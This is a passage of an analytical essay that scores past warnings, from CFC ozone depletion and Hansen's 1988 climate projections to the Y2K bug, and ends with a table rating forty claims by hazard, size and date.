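The chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone (O₃) and passes it to a loose oxygen atom. This turns the ozone and the loose atom into ordinary oxygen and leaves the chlorine free to repeat the process. Eventually the chlorine reacts with methane and becomes hydrogen chloride, which is harmless to ozone, but another reaction can release it. A single chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

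Molina and Rowland estimated that CFCs would last 40 to 150 years in the atmosphere. Even if production stayed at its 1972 rate, the concentration would eventually reach 10 to 30 times its level at the time. The damage would keep growing for a while after people noticed it, because the gases take years to rise. Molina and Rowland did not say how much ozone would disappear. They noted that they had considered only reactions between gases, and that almost nothing was known about how chlorine reacted on the surface of particles.

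### The campaign against spray cans

In September 1974 Rowland and Molina called publicly for a ban on releasing CFCs. Environmental groups took up the cause, newspapers covered it heavily, and many Americans switched to roll-on deodorants and pump sprays. By 1977 American demand for aerosol products had fallen by about two-thirds from its peak. The US government banned CFCs as spray-can propellants in 1978, according to the University of Leicester's *Ozone and CFC's*. This was a large cut, because the United States had accounted for almost half the world's CFC use in the mid-1970s. European shoppers reacted much less, and in 1979 the European Community settled for a voluntary limit on production.

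Estimates of how much ozone would be lost kept changing. In 1976 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences put the eventual loss at 7.5 per cent if the world went on using CFCs. *New assessments of ozone depletion* (Jacobs 1980) reported that the academy's next panel had more than doubled the figure, to 16.5 per cent. A British government report doubted that such estimates meant much. Later academy reports lowered the figure to between 5 and 9 per cent in 1982, and to between 2 and 4 per cent in 1984. The models depended on the speeds of dozens of chemical reactions, which chemists kept measuring more accurately.

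These revisions greatly reduced the expected harm. The 1982 report predicted 12,000 to 30,000 extra cases of skin cancer for every 1 per cent of ozone lost, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986). At that rate, a 16.5 per cent loss would mean roughly 200,000 to 500,000 extra cases, while a 2 per cent loss would mean 24,000 to 60,000. Anyone who followed the science in 1984 could reasonably have concluded that the original warnings had been too strong.

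### The hole nobody predicted

In May 1985 Joe Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that spring ozone over their station had fallen by about 40 per cent in roughly a decade. No model had predicted anything like this loss, and the researchers had at first suspected a faulty instrument. Satellite data then showed that the loss covered an area as large as the United States.

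The Antarctic ozone hole was caused by reactions on the surfaces of cloud particles, a kind of reaction that Molina and Rowland had left out. In the Antarctic winter, a ring of strong winds called the polar vortex traps air in the stratosphere, which gets cold enough for thin clouds to form. Chlorine compounds that don't harm ozone as gases react on the cloud particles and become compounds that sunlight easily breaks apart. When the sun returns in spring, it quickly releases the chlorine.

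In September 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Scientists had not yet proved that chlorine caused the ozone hole. That same month, researchers flying instruments into the hole found that ozone fell sharply where chlorine monoxide (ClO) rose. Because CFCs last so long in the atmosphere, the original treaty would only have slowed their build-up. Governments therefore tightened it several times, and rich countries stopped almost all CFC production by 1996. Poorer countries had until 2010 and received money to help them switch.

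### Industry and the cost of substitutes

DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, promised in 1975 to stop making them if sound evidence showed that they were dangerous. In early March 1988 its chairman was still telling senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Later that month, after an international panel reported that ozone had also fallen over the northern hemisphere, the company announced that it would phase out CFCs. By then it stood to gain from a ban on cheap CFCs, which would create a market for expensive substitutes. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007) credits American companies with leading the search for those substitutes.

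The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty would cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits of more than $3 trillion, mostly from preventing deaths from skin cancer. Much of the switch was cheap. Some electronics firms that had cleaned circuit boards with CFCs found that they could use water or skip the cleaning. But when the United States banned CFC asthma inhalers at the end of 2008, patients' average out-of-pocket cost rose from about $14 to $25. Many of the first substitutes for CFCs were also strong greenhouse gases, which governments agreed in 2016 to phase down.

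*Doomsday Déjà vu*, published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a group that campaigns against regulation, argues that the threat was overstated and the treaty's costs were substantial. The costs were real but small compared with the official estimate of the benefits. The lack of a disaster since 1987 can't settle whether the threat was overstated, because the treaty may have prevented one (the preparedness paradox). Settling that question requires an estimate of what would have happened without the treaty.

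### The world avoided

CFCs spread through the whole atmosphere, so researchers can't use any country to see what would have happened without regulation. They have to simulate it. Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, compared two simulations from a model that combined atmospheric chemistry, winds and sunlight. In one, nobody ever regulated CFCs and similar chemicals, and production grew by 3 per cent a year. The other followed the path expected under the treaty (NASA, *What Would have Happened to the Ozone Layer*).

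Without regulation, the simulated world had lost 17 per cent of its ozone by 2020 and 67 per cent by 2065, compared with 1980. Polar ozone holes lasted all year. In the 2050s the lower stratosphere over the tropics became cold enough for the cloud reactions that destroy ozone over Antarctica, and the tropical ozone at that height almost vanished. By 2060 the ultraviolet light that causes sunburn had more than doubled in summer at the latitudes of Europe and the United States.

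The 2065 figure is too extreme to be a realistic forecast. Growth of 3 per cent a year, well below the almost 9 per cent the industry had been achieving in the United States, would still have raised production to nearly fifteen times its 1974 level by 2065. People would surely have acted before then, once they were getting sunburnt within minutes. The blog post *It's official* also points out that the simulation left out how much the extra CFCs, which are powerful greenhouse gases, would warm the sea.

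Simulations of the recent past need fewer assumptions. In 2015 Martyn Chipperfield and colleagues simulated the ozone layer using each year's actual weather and the chlorine levels expected without the Montreal Protocol. By 2013 the Antarctic hole would have been 40 per cent larger, and in the cold spring of 2011 a deep hole would have opened over the Arctic. Ozone over the northern middle latitudes would have been about 15 per cent below its earlier level, more than twice the actual loss.

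### Is the ozone layer recovering?

The 2025 Antarctic ozone hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to the World Meteorological Organization (WMO, 2026). At its worst it was missing 36.7 million tons of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million between 1990 and 2010. But the 2026 hole was the seventh largest by area in 48 years of records, averaging 25 million square kilometres at the height of the season, the US weather and ocean agency NOAA (2026) reported in November.

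The difference was mostly due to weather. An unusually strong and wide polar vortex in 2026 gave the clouds more room to form. In NOAA's announcement, Paul Newman, who led the 2009 simulation, estimates that the same weather would have produced a hole about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if the chemicals had still been at their 2000 peak. NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026) reports that the hole was shallower than other large ones.

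The amount of ozone-destroying chemicals is a steadier measure of recovery than the size of the hole in any one year. Since 2000, the amount over Antarctica has fallen about a third of the way back to its level before the hole appeared, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. In 2025 Peidong Wang and colleagues compared changes in Antarctic ozone by month and altitude with simulations, and concluded with 95 per cent confidence that the decline in these chemicals was helping the ozone recover. According to the United Nations assessment of 2022, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 in most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic.

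The treaty has a gap that may delay the ozone layer's recovery. It exempts chemicals that factories use up in making other products, because governments assumed that only 0.5 per cent would leak. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) found in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that emissions of these chemicals are holding the recovery back.

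### Why the ozone warning counts as averted

Of all the warnings so far, this one has the best claim to the verdict "averted". Rowland and Molina called for an end to releasing CFCs. People largely complied, and Sunstein puts the fall in global emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals at over 95 per cent. The warning clearly prompted the change, since nobody had any other reason to give up a cheap, safe and useful gas. The remedy was not already on its way, as it had been for Crookes's nitrogen and Ehrlich's wheat.

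The evidence about what would have happened without the treaty is also strong, even though there was no natural experiment. Chemists measured the reactions in the laboratory, researchers using aircraft found chlorine where the ozone was disappearing, and ozone began to recover after the chemicals declined. Researchers can therefore check models of a world without the treaty against the observed ozone hole.

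Not all the harm was averted. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) predicted thousands of extra skin cancers over the following fifty years. The warning of a hazard proved correct over Antarctica, but experts' early estimates of global damage were wrong by a factor of several, some too high and others too low. They also completely failed to predict the worst damage. Some popular stories were wrong too. In the early 1990s journalists reported that the ozone hole was blinding sheep in southern Chile, but researchers who examined the animals found an ordinary eye infection.

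### Hansen's three scenarios

James Hansen, who ran a NASA climate institute in New York, testified to a Senate committee on 23 June 1988, during a heatwave and drought. He said he was 99 per cent confident that the world's warming was not a chance variation, and he presented a computer model's projections for three possible futures. In Scenario A, emissions grew faster and faster. They grew more slowly in Scenario B, which he and his colleagues called "perhaps the most plausible of the three". In Scenario C, people cut emissions so drastically that greenhouse gases stopped building up after 2000.

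Scenario B overestimated the rate of warming between 1988 and 2017 by about 54 per cent. A projection like this combines a guess about how much gas people will emit with a calculation of how the climate will respond, so the error could have come from either part or both. Critics have nonetheless used such figures to dismiss the model, and one of them, the climatologist Patrick Michaels, showed Congress only Scenario A in 1998.

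### Correcting a forecast for its assumptions

Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020) found a way to separate the two in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*. They scored 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001, each from its publication until 2017 or the year it ended. First they compared the projected temperatures with the observed ones. Ten of the 17 were consistent with what happened, four were too warm and three were too cool.

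Then they corrected for the assumptions. Climate scientists measure the push that greenhouse gases and other pollution give to the climate in watts per square metre, and call it forcing. The researchers divided the change in temperature by the change in forcing, in each model and in the real world, and multiplied the result by 3.7, the forcing from doubling the carbon dioxide in the air:

implied warming = 3.7 × (change in temperature / change in forcing)

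Suppose a model assumed that forcing would rise by 2 watts per square meter and projected 1°C of warming, but forcing rose by only 1 watt per square meter and the world warmed by 0.5°C. The formula gives 1.85°C in both cases. The model projected twice as much warming as occurred, but the entire error came from its assumption about what people would do rather than from its physics.

After this correction, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. The researchers also gave each projection a skill score, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting no change.

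| Projection | Skill on temperature alone | Skill after correcting for forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Mitchell, 1970 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Rasool and Schneider, 1971 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Hansen, 1988, Scenario A | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| Hansen, 1988, Scenario B | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Hansen, 1988, Scenario C | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| First UN climate assessment, 1990 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

The correction does not flatter every model, and the average score was 0.69 both before and after it. Some models from the 1970s had predicted the temperature well because two mistakes cancelled out. They ignored the time the oceans take to warm, which made them too sensitive, and they also ignored every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide. Scenario C came closer to the real temperature than Scenario B although it assumed deep cuts that nobody made. (Its low corrected score is partly the method's fault, because the formula works badly when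 forcing stops rising.)

Even with this correction, Hansen's model warmed too much. Scenario B projected 1.54 times the observed warming, while its forcing grew 1.27 times as fast as in reality, so the model produced about 1.21 times as much warming for each unit of forcing. About a third of that excess comes from comparing the model's air temperatures with measurements that use water temperatures at sea. The rest is within the range of uncertainty, but it is also consistent with the model's warming of 4.2°C when carbon dioxide doubled, compared with today's best estimate of about 3°C.

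Gavin Schmidt, a co-author, now runs the institute where Hansen built his model, so he has an interest in the result. But the team published its data and code, so anyone can repeat the scoring, according to RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists. The test was also harder than the one World3 passed. In the early 1970s many people thought the world had been cooling for decades, so a model that predicted warming could easily have been wrong.

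Scenario B overestimated forcing mainly by including too much methane and too many CFCs and related gases. Hansen's team had assumed that CFC emissions would level off, but the Montreal Protocol nearly ended them. So a treaty meant to protect the ozone layer also prevented some of the warming that Scenario B projected.

The same method can score any conditional warning if its author stated in advance how much harm a given amount of the cause would do. An evaluator measures the actual amount of the cause, uses the author's rule to calculate the expected harm, and compares that with the actual harm. This would not improve the score of Ehrlich's famine forecast, because it was unconditional. And someone who had planned a sea wall around Scenario B would still have built it too high, whether the forecast was wrong about the amount of the cause or about its effect.

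### The End of Nature and the claims with dates

Most people learned about global warming from journalists and campaigners rather than from models. Bill McKibben's *The End of Nature* (1989) was the first book on the subject for a wide audience. Its main argument, that people had ended nature as something separate from themselves by changing the air everywhere, was philosophical and can't be tested against temperature records. McKibben took his temperature forecasts from scientists, and those have held up about as well as the models. But he also wrote that a few more decades of uncontrolled fossil-fuel use would burn us up. Fossil-fuel emissions have since risen by about 70 per cent, and that forecast, taken literally, has failed.

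Other popular claims went further than the science and included time frames. In March 2000 the British climate scientist David Viner told *The Independent* that within a few years snow in Britain would be "a very rare and exciting event". Heavy snow closed schools across the country in 2009 and 2010. Official projections had described a decline over many decades rather than a few years, and snow has become less common in Britain.

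In December 2009 Al Gore, the former US vice-president, cited a 75 per cent chance that the Arctic Ocean would be free of ice for part of the summer within five to seven years. In September 2025 it still had about 4.6 million square kilometres of ice at its lowest point. A forecast with those odds should fail one time in four, so this miss does not prove the odds were wrong, though the scientist whose work Gore cited said that he would not have put a number on it. Most models in the UN assessment of 2007 projected that summer ice would last until late in the century, but the ice has shrunk faster than most of them projected.

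Some famous failures are partly misquotations. In 1989 Noel Brown, a United Nations environment official, said that rising seas could wipe out entire nations if the warming trend was not reversed by 2000. That year was his deadline for action, though people often repeat it as the date by which the nations would be gone. His prediction about the nations has not yet been tested. In 2001 a journalist reported that Hansen had expected part of Manhattan's West Side Highway to be under water within twenty years of their conversation in the late 1980s. The journalist later said that he had asked about forty years, and had asked Hansen to assume twice as much carbon dioxide in the air. Carbon dioxide will not reach that level by 2028, when the forty years end, so the condition will not be met.

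### Why governments treated the two warnings differently

Sunstein explains the difference mainly by what each treaty would cost the United States. Official estimates showed that Americans would gain from cutting CFCs even if no other country did. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set limits on greenhouse gases for rich countries, but influential studies suggested that the United States would lose by joining even if every other member kept its promises. President George W. Bush rejected the treaty in 2001.

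The sociologist Reiner Grundmann (2012), in *Ozone Histories of Convenience*, disputes that cost-benefit analysis deserves so much credit for the Montreal Protocol. The order of events partly supports him, because Americans had given up most spray cans, and the government had banned CFC propellants, about ten years before the estimates Sunstein relies on. But cheap substitutes made those early steps easy, and they also made the later estimates favorable. A pump spray, for example, costs little more than an aerosol. Fossil fuels are harder to replace, and they still provide about four-fifths of the world's energy.

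The results are also very different. The WMO put the average temperature at about 1.44°C above the late nineteenth-century level in 2025, the latest full year, and at 1.55°C above it in 2024. Hansen's hazard claim, that greenhouse gases would keep warming the planet, was correct. Some later warming has probably been averted. In 2025 the United Nations Environment Programme estimated that current policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming this century, while estimates made around 2015 were well above 3°C. Subsidies that governments introduced because of climate warnings helped to make solar power cheap, but it is uncertain how much of the fall in projected warming they explain.

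## The year 2000 computer bug

The last of these warnings concerned an exact date, 1 January 2000. Many computers stored only the last two digits of a year, so they might treat "00" as 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and only minor problems occurred that day. People still disagree about whether the repairs were the reason. But some countries and firms did very little to prepare, so their results can be compared with those of others that did more, which was not possible for the ozone layer.

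### A subtraction that goes wrong

In the early 1960s, computer memory cost about $1 for each byte, or character, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* (1999). Programmers saved money by leaving the "19" out of years, and assumed that somebody would replace their work long before 2000. Instead, companies kept adding to the old programs, and newer programs had to exchange data with them.

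Two-digit years cause errors when a program subtracts one year from another. For a loan from 1 July 1998 to 1 July 2005, a bank should charge interest for 2005 − 1998 = 7 years. With two digits, the bank's program calculates 05 − 98 = −93. It might then crash, or ignore the minus sign and charge 93 years of interest. Some computers were already rejecting credit cards that expired in 2000, because the cards seemed to have expired almost a century earlier.

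The software engineer Martyn Thomas (2017) listed five date problems, the biggest of which was two-digit years. Some programmers had also forgotten that 2000 was a leap year, unlike most years ending in 00.

The best repair was to store all four digits. Where there was no room for them, programmers could make the computer read 00 to 50 as 2000 to 2050, and 51 to 99 as 1951 to 1999, as The Conversation describes. The bank's program would then get the right answer, although the same problem would return in the 2050s. Chips built into lifts, pumps and medical devices were harder to repair, and owners often had to replace the equipment.

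### Engineers, officials and best-sellers

Engineers warned that unrepaired systems would crash or give wrong answers. They already had examples. In December 1997, 7 per cent of a group of 128 large American companies had experienced date problems, and by the following March the figure was 37 per cent. An international food retailer set the computers in one of its stores forward to 2000, and within five minutes the tills, safes, security and temperature controls had all shut down. At midnight on New Year's Eve 1996, all 660 process-control computers at a New Zealand aluminium smelter stopped at once. A plant in Tasmania shut down two hours later, when it was midnight there. (The smelters' fault was a leap-year error, but it showed that a date could stop a factory.)

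Officials forecast disruption rather than collapse. In 1998 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, expected significant short-term economic harm. In February 1999 the Senate committee said it had no data to suggest a national collapse, but it expected some disruptions, with worse ones abroad. It published predictions from the Gartner Group, a research company, of how many organisations would have at least one "mission-critical" failure, meaning one that stopped production, endangered health or lost a lot of money.

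| Predicted share with a critical failure | Countries | Industries |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | United States, Britain, Canada, Sweden | Banking, insurance |
| 33% | Italy, France, Spain, South Korea | Telecommunications, retail |
| 50% | Germany, Japan, India | Electricity, water, chemicals |
| 66% | Russia, China, Nigeria | Education, health care, food processing |

Gartner thought that only one failure in ten would last more than three days.

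Popular books covered much longer failures. In *Time Bomb 2000*, the software expert Edward Yourdon and his daughter Jennifer advised readers how to cope with failures affecting jobs, electricity, banks, hospitals and other services, whether each lasted two days, a month, a year or ten years, according to a description on AbeBooks. The book reached the New York Times business best-seller list, according to MIT Libraries. Its publisher called it "realistic, practical, and terrifying" in a synopsis reproduced by Blackwell's.

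Some programmers thought the Yourdons were being sensible. In *Time Bomb 2000*, a review for other programmers, Glassborow (1998) praised the Yourdons' book for avoiding both complacency and "prophecies of doom". But telling families to plan for a ten-year failure makes sense only if such a failure is reasonably likely.

### What the repairs cost

The US Department of Commerce estimated that American government and business spent about $100 billion on the bug, or roughly $360 for every American. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the final report of the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, reports worldwide estimates of $320 billion to $500 billion. These figures are rough because organisations never agreed on what to count.

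Much of the money went to paying people to read, correct and test old programs. Some of the spending had other benefits. Most organisations had never made a complete list of their computer systems, and many found some that they could switch off. Others bought new equipment that they would have needed a few years later anyway.

### What failed

The Senate committee's final report lists hundreds of faults around the world, none of which caused serious disruption. The committee could not check every fault or confirm that the date change had caused it.

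| Sector | In the United States | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Power and heating | Seven nuclear plants had minor faults in systems unrelated to safety | A boiler pump failed in Russia's far east, leaving 8,900 people without heat |
| Health | A bank's fault delayed $50 million of Medicare payments by a day | Dialysis machines failed in Egypt |
| Finance | Some shops charged customers' cards twice | Hong Kong's futures exchange miscalculated option prices |
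| Government | A ground station for a spy satellite system failed | A court in Bari, Italy, erased its data for 1999 |
| Business | Godiva, a chocolate maker, lost all its systems for up to three hours | Cash registers failed at 7-Eleven shops in Norway |

Some of the repairs caused trouble too. A telephone company's software update for 2000 filled the government pages of Milwaukee's phone book with errors. Lamonts, an American clothing chain, blamed its bankruptcy partly on the unexpected cost of its repairs.

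In one of the worst failures, a hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave 154 of them wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Staff did not find the fault until May 2000. Some of the women who had been told their risk was low had babies with the condition.

Chips built into equipment caused far less trouble than feared. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2 to 3 per cent of these chips to fail. Tests late in 1999 put the figure at 0.001 per cent, so the forecasts were 2,000 to 3,000 times too high. When such equipment went wrong, it usually displayed the wrong information and kept working, according to the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which coordinated national efforts with United Nations support.

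### The case that most of the money was wasted

The economist John Quiggin doubted the danger in newspaper columns before 2000. In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2004) argued that most of the money spent preparing for the bug had been wasted. He thought organisations should have repaired a few essential systems in advance and fixed others only if they broke, an approach called "fix on failure".

His best evidence is that countries and firms that did little to prepare had few serious problems, although experts had predicted the worst for them. Italy's official body for the problem did not meet until February 1999. That November, a British business group advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year. Much of Eastern Europe did almost nothing to prepare. Yet Italy's reported failures were mostly in courts, town halls and billing systems,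 and no country had a long national blackout or a banking collapse.

In a 1998 survey, two-fifths of American small firms knew about the problem but planned to do nothing before 2000. The survey's author warned that more than 330,000 firms risked closing until they fixed their computers, and that another 370,000 could be temporarily crippled. Shortly before the new year, CBS News reported that President Clinton was still worried about small businesses, developing countries, schools and hospitals. The President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, which led the American effort, later found few reports of failures among small firms. Quiggin says that unprepared schools also escaped serious trouble, but gives no figures.

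Quiggin also thought people could have known this by mid-1999. Gartner had estimated that 35 per cent of failures would happen that year, as companies began working with dates in 2000. He knew of no critical failures in 1999, so he argued that the best estimate for 2000 was also none.

That is too confident, because having no failures could have been luck. If the true average was three critical failures in 1999, there was a 5 per cent chance (e⁻³) of having none. Gartner's percentages would then imply an average of between five and six more from the start of 2000 (3 × 65/35). Still, the lack of critical failures in 1999 was good evidence against hundreds of them, at least in the systems that had already begun to use the new dates.

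He was right about built-in chips, and for a good reason. Many devices lose the date when somebody changes the battery, so a sensible designer would not have made them depend on the date. But he also suggested that earlier leap years had caused no trouble worth reporting, and the two smelters are a counterexample.

Quiggin attributes the overspending to the risks managers faced. They risked blame and lawsuits if they skipped repairs and something broke, but if they spent too much, they could say afterwards that the spending had prevented a disaster.

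### Why did the unprepared do so well?

Defenders of the repairs accuse critics like Quiggin of falling for the preparedness paradox. They offer several explanations for why countries and firms that did little had so few problems.

One explanation is that those countries relied less on computers. This is plausible for very poor countries, where staff could often go back to paper. But Quiggin points out that Italy had computers everywhere, and that old systems, which less advanced countries were more likely to have, should have been the most vulnerable. The International Y2K Cooperation Center's figures also count against this explanation. Its spending index, which adjusts for the number of automated systems in each country, ranges from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria. Having fewer systems therefore doesn't explain why Bulgaria spent so much less, although its systems may have been simpler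 or less important.

According to a better explanation in The Conversation, software companies sent corrected versions all over the world, which protected customers who had made no effort themselves. Quiggin replies that this doesn't fit the official claim that somebody had to check huge numbers of individual devices. He also asks why Australia did not copy Italy and let others do the work. Both points are fair, but somebody still had to correct the software first.

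The clearest comparison in this case is between customers who installed these corrections and customers who did not. Shops that skipped a free upgrade to CyberCash's payment software charged shoppers twice. Shops that did not update a similar product, ICVerify, could not settle their card payments at the end of the day. A small trucking firm in Portland lost access to its accounts because it had not upgraded its BizWorks software. Lifts and air conditioning failed in government buildings in Kazakhstan that lacked an upgrade from Johnson Controls. Customers who upgraded had the same products, so differences in technology cannot explain the failures. The examples show that the fault was real and the repair worked. They also support Quiggin's argument, because the failures did limited damage and the users could install the upgrade afterwards.

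Late starters also had cheaper and better tools, according to the International Y2K Cooperation Center. In 1996 experts estimated that repairs to large business systems would cost $1 to $2 per line of code, and they expected the price to rise above $4 by 1998. Instead, automatic tools cut it to a few cents. Late starters could also skip equipment that others had already found to be safe. These advantages probably explain much of Italy's success, and they mean some countries were better prepared by the end of 1999 than outsiders realised. They do not help explain how small firms that did nothing fared. The fall in price also suggests that many early starters paid too much, although late starters benefited from what the early starters had learned.

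Finally, some countries may have hidden their failures. Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the Senate committee, said that people abroad had denied some problems out of embarrassment, Deseret News reported. The committee found 32 countries that had officially reported no incidents although reliable news services had reported some. But these included Britain, Canada and Australia, which had prepared carefully, so secrecy cannot explain why unprepared countries seemed to do as well. Governments would also have struggled to hide large failures such as a national blackout, though they could have hidden smaller ones such as a faulty payroll system.

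Comparing Britain and France gives some idea of how much preparation helped. They are neighbours of similar size and wealth, but the Senate committee ranked Britain among the best-prepared countries and thought most of continental Europe was too relaxed. A director of a leading French bank had called the bug an American and British conspiracy to distract people from the new European currency. Afterwards, more than 15 per cent of French small businesses reported malfunctions, compared with about 5 per cent of British private firms. The surveys covered different kinds of firm, so the true difference may be smaller. Preparation probably prevented malfunctions, but most of the malfunctions in France were not serious.

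Some of those who skipped repairs lost little, but these comparisons cannot show what would have happened if nobody had repaired anything. An American shop that ignored the problem still had electricity, telephones and a bank because other organisations had checked their systems. Multinational companies also pushed suppliers in less-prepared countries to make repairs.

### How the three levels of warning did

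Engineers were partly right that unrepaired software would fail, because some of it did. In large systems that handled pay, benefits and bank accounts, organisations averted the harm by making the repair engineers had identified, and they made it because of the warning. Tests and the experience of customers who skipped upgrades showed what the fault could do. The separate warning about chips built into equipment proved wrong.

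Officials' forecasts were more accurate for their own country than for others. The Senate committee's cautious forecast for the United States was about right, though the disruptions were milder than it had feared. Nobody counted mission-critical failures afterwards, so Gartner's percentages cannot be scored exactly, but its figures for France and Britain were more than twice the shares of firms that later reported any malfunction. The forecasts of serious trouble in unprepared countries and small firms were wrong, although late repairs partly explain the error about countries. By September 1999 the International Y2K Cooperation Center was correctly predicting few, if any, serious disruptions.

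The popular warnings of collapse were also wrong. Repairs elsewhere may have protected the least-prepared countries from some harm, but nothing that happened there suggests computers would have stopped working for a year, let alone ten. The computer scientist Peter Norvig, who had expected little disruption, later wrote that Yourdon "was as wrong as can be".

### Repair in advance or fix on failure?

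A repair is worth making in advance if it costs less than the probability of a failure multiplied by the damage the failure would do. Gartner estimated that recovering from a critical failure would cost between $20,000 and $3.5 million. Even with a 66 per cent chance of failure, a small firm facing a $20,000 recovery should have spent no more than about $13,000 on prevention. Many small firms could reasonably have installed any free upgrades and waited to see whether anything failed.

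The same calculation gives a limit of about $2.3 million for a failure at the top of Gartner's range. AT&T, the American telephone company, expected to spend $900 million, which could make sense only if it feared many failures at once or far more damage than Gartner estimated. Both are possible for a company with so many customers, and Gartner had left out the cost of lawsuits.

Fixing on failure works only if somebody notices the failure quickly and can repair it before it does much harm. In Sheffield, nobody noticed for months. A programmer who had worked on medical laboratory software commented on Quiggin's *Y2K*, a blog post written 25 years later, that samples spoil and urgent tests pile up while a laboratory's computers are down. Large organisations would also have been competing for the same programmers if they had all waited until January 2000.

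Quiggin accepts that essential systems needed repairs in advance, so the disagreement is about how many systems were essential. Banks, hospitals and benefit offices were right to repair theirs, but checking fax machines and microwave ovens, as some organisations did, was a waste. Nobody knows how much was spent on each kind of work. Australia spent an estimated A$12 billion, and its official report on the programme was 17 pages long and did not compare the costs with the benefits.

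## How the warnings compare

Most of the warnings, like those about the year 2000 bug, were right about some things and wrong about others, so counting claims is fairer than counting books or campaigns. The table lists forty claims from the eight groups. "Observed" means somebody had already seen the effect in the field, in a laboratory or in a test. "Trend" means the author extended a past trend into the future, and "argument" means the author reasoned about something that had not happened yet.

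| Group | Claim | Part | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pesticides | Heavy spraying would go on killing birds and stopping them breeding | Hazard | Observed | Averted |
| Pesticides | Insects would keep becoming resistant | Hazard | Observed | Borne out |
| Pesticides | DDT causes some human cancer | Hazard | Observed | Untested |
| Pesticides | Robins and bald eagles might die out | Size | Trend | Failed |
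| Pesticides | Cancer would increase greatly | Size | Trend | Failed |
| Computers | Automation would take over repetitive factory work | Hazard | Argument | Borne out (partly) |
| Computers | Governments and companies would keep far more personal records | Hazard | Argument | Borne out |
| Computers | A federal databank would operate without legal limits | Hazard | Argument | Averted |
| Computers | Powerful machines would follow instructions too literally | Hazard | Argument | Untested |
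| Computers | Unemployment would exceed that of the 1930s by 1970 | Size and date | Argument | Failed |
| Computers | A job crisis was imminent in 1964 | Date | Argument | Failed |
| Computers | Up to 90 million American jobs might go, and factory workers would vanish by 2020 | Size and date | Argument | Failed |
| Population | Population would outgrow its food | Hazard | Trend | Prevented by something else |
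| Population | Hundreds of millions would starve in the 1970s | Size and date | Trend | Failed |
| Population | Population would approach infinity in 2026 | Size and date | Trend | Prevented by something else |
| Limits to growth | Growth would end in a sudden decline | Hazard | Trend | Untested |
| Limits to growth | Land would be desperately short before 2000 | Date | Trend | Prevented by something else |
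| Limits to growth | Industrial output per person would fall from about 2015 | Date | Trend | Failed |
| Nuclear | A reactor would have a serious accident | Hazard | Observed | Borne out |
| Nuclear | Nuclear war would cause a nuclear winter | Hazard | Argument | Untested |
| Nuclear | A reactor accident could kill about 45,000 people | Size | Argument | Failed |
| Nuclear | A nuclear weapon would go off by 1970 | Date | Argument | Failed |
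| Nuclear | Humanity would probably die out by 2000 | Size and date | Argument | Untested |
| Genes and nanomachines | Weeds and insects would become resistant to modified crops | Hazard | Observed | Borne out |
| Genes and nanomachines | Modified crops would reduce wildlife in fields | Hazard | Argument | Borne out (partly) |
| Genes and nanomachines | A few companies would charge farmers more for seed | Hazard | Argument | Borne out |
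| Genes and nanomachines | Ordinary gene splicing would start an epidemic | Hazard | Argument | Failed |
| Genes and nanomachines | Modified food would make many people ill | Hazard | Argument | Failed |
| Genes and nanomachines | Self-copying machines would consume living things | Hazard | Argument | Untested |
| Genes and nanomachines | Modified crops would ruin farmers | Size | Argument | Failed |
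| Ozone and climate | CFCs would destroy ozone | Hazard | Observed | Averted |
| Ozone and climate | Greenhouse gases would keep warming the planet | Hazard | Observed | Borne out |
| Ozone and climate | How much warming a given rise in these gases would cause | Size | Observed | Borne out |
| Ozone and climate | A few more decades of fossil fuels would burn us up | Size and date | Trend | Failed |
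| Ozone and climate | Snow would be very rare in Britain within a few years | Date | Trend | Failed |
| Year 2000 bug | Unrepaired pay, benefit and bank systems would fail | Hazard | Observed | Averted |
| Year 2000 bug | The United States would have some disruption but no collapse | Size | Observed | Borne out |
| Year 2000 bug | Two to three per cent of built-in chips would fail | Size | Argument | Failed |
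| Year 2000 bug | Unprepared countries and small firms would have serious trouble | Size | Argument | Failed |
| Year 2000 bug | Essential services might fail for months or years | Size | Argument | Failed |

### Counting the hits

Six of the forty claims are untested. For the other 34, the hit rate depends on how one counts the four averted harms.

| Rule | Hits | Claims counted | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
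| An averted harm is a success | 14 | 34 | 41% |
| An averted harm is a failure | 10 | 34 | 29% |
| Averted harms are left out | 10 | 30 | 33% |

How to score a warning when the harm was averted depends on the question. Somebody deciding whether to believe a warning wants to know what would happen if everyone ignored it, so they should count an averted harm as a success. An insurer who only wants to know how often predicted disasters happen should count it as a failure. Leaving averted harms out would bias the comparison, because it removes some of the warnings that did the most good.

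Other ways of counting widen the range further. The rate rises to 50 per cent if the three harms that something else prevented also count as successes, on the ground that the danger was real. It falls to 25 per cent if both those harms and the untested claims count as failures. Two people who agree on all forty verdicts could therefore report success rates as different as 25 and 50 per cent.

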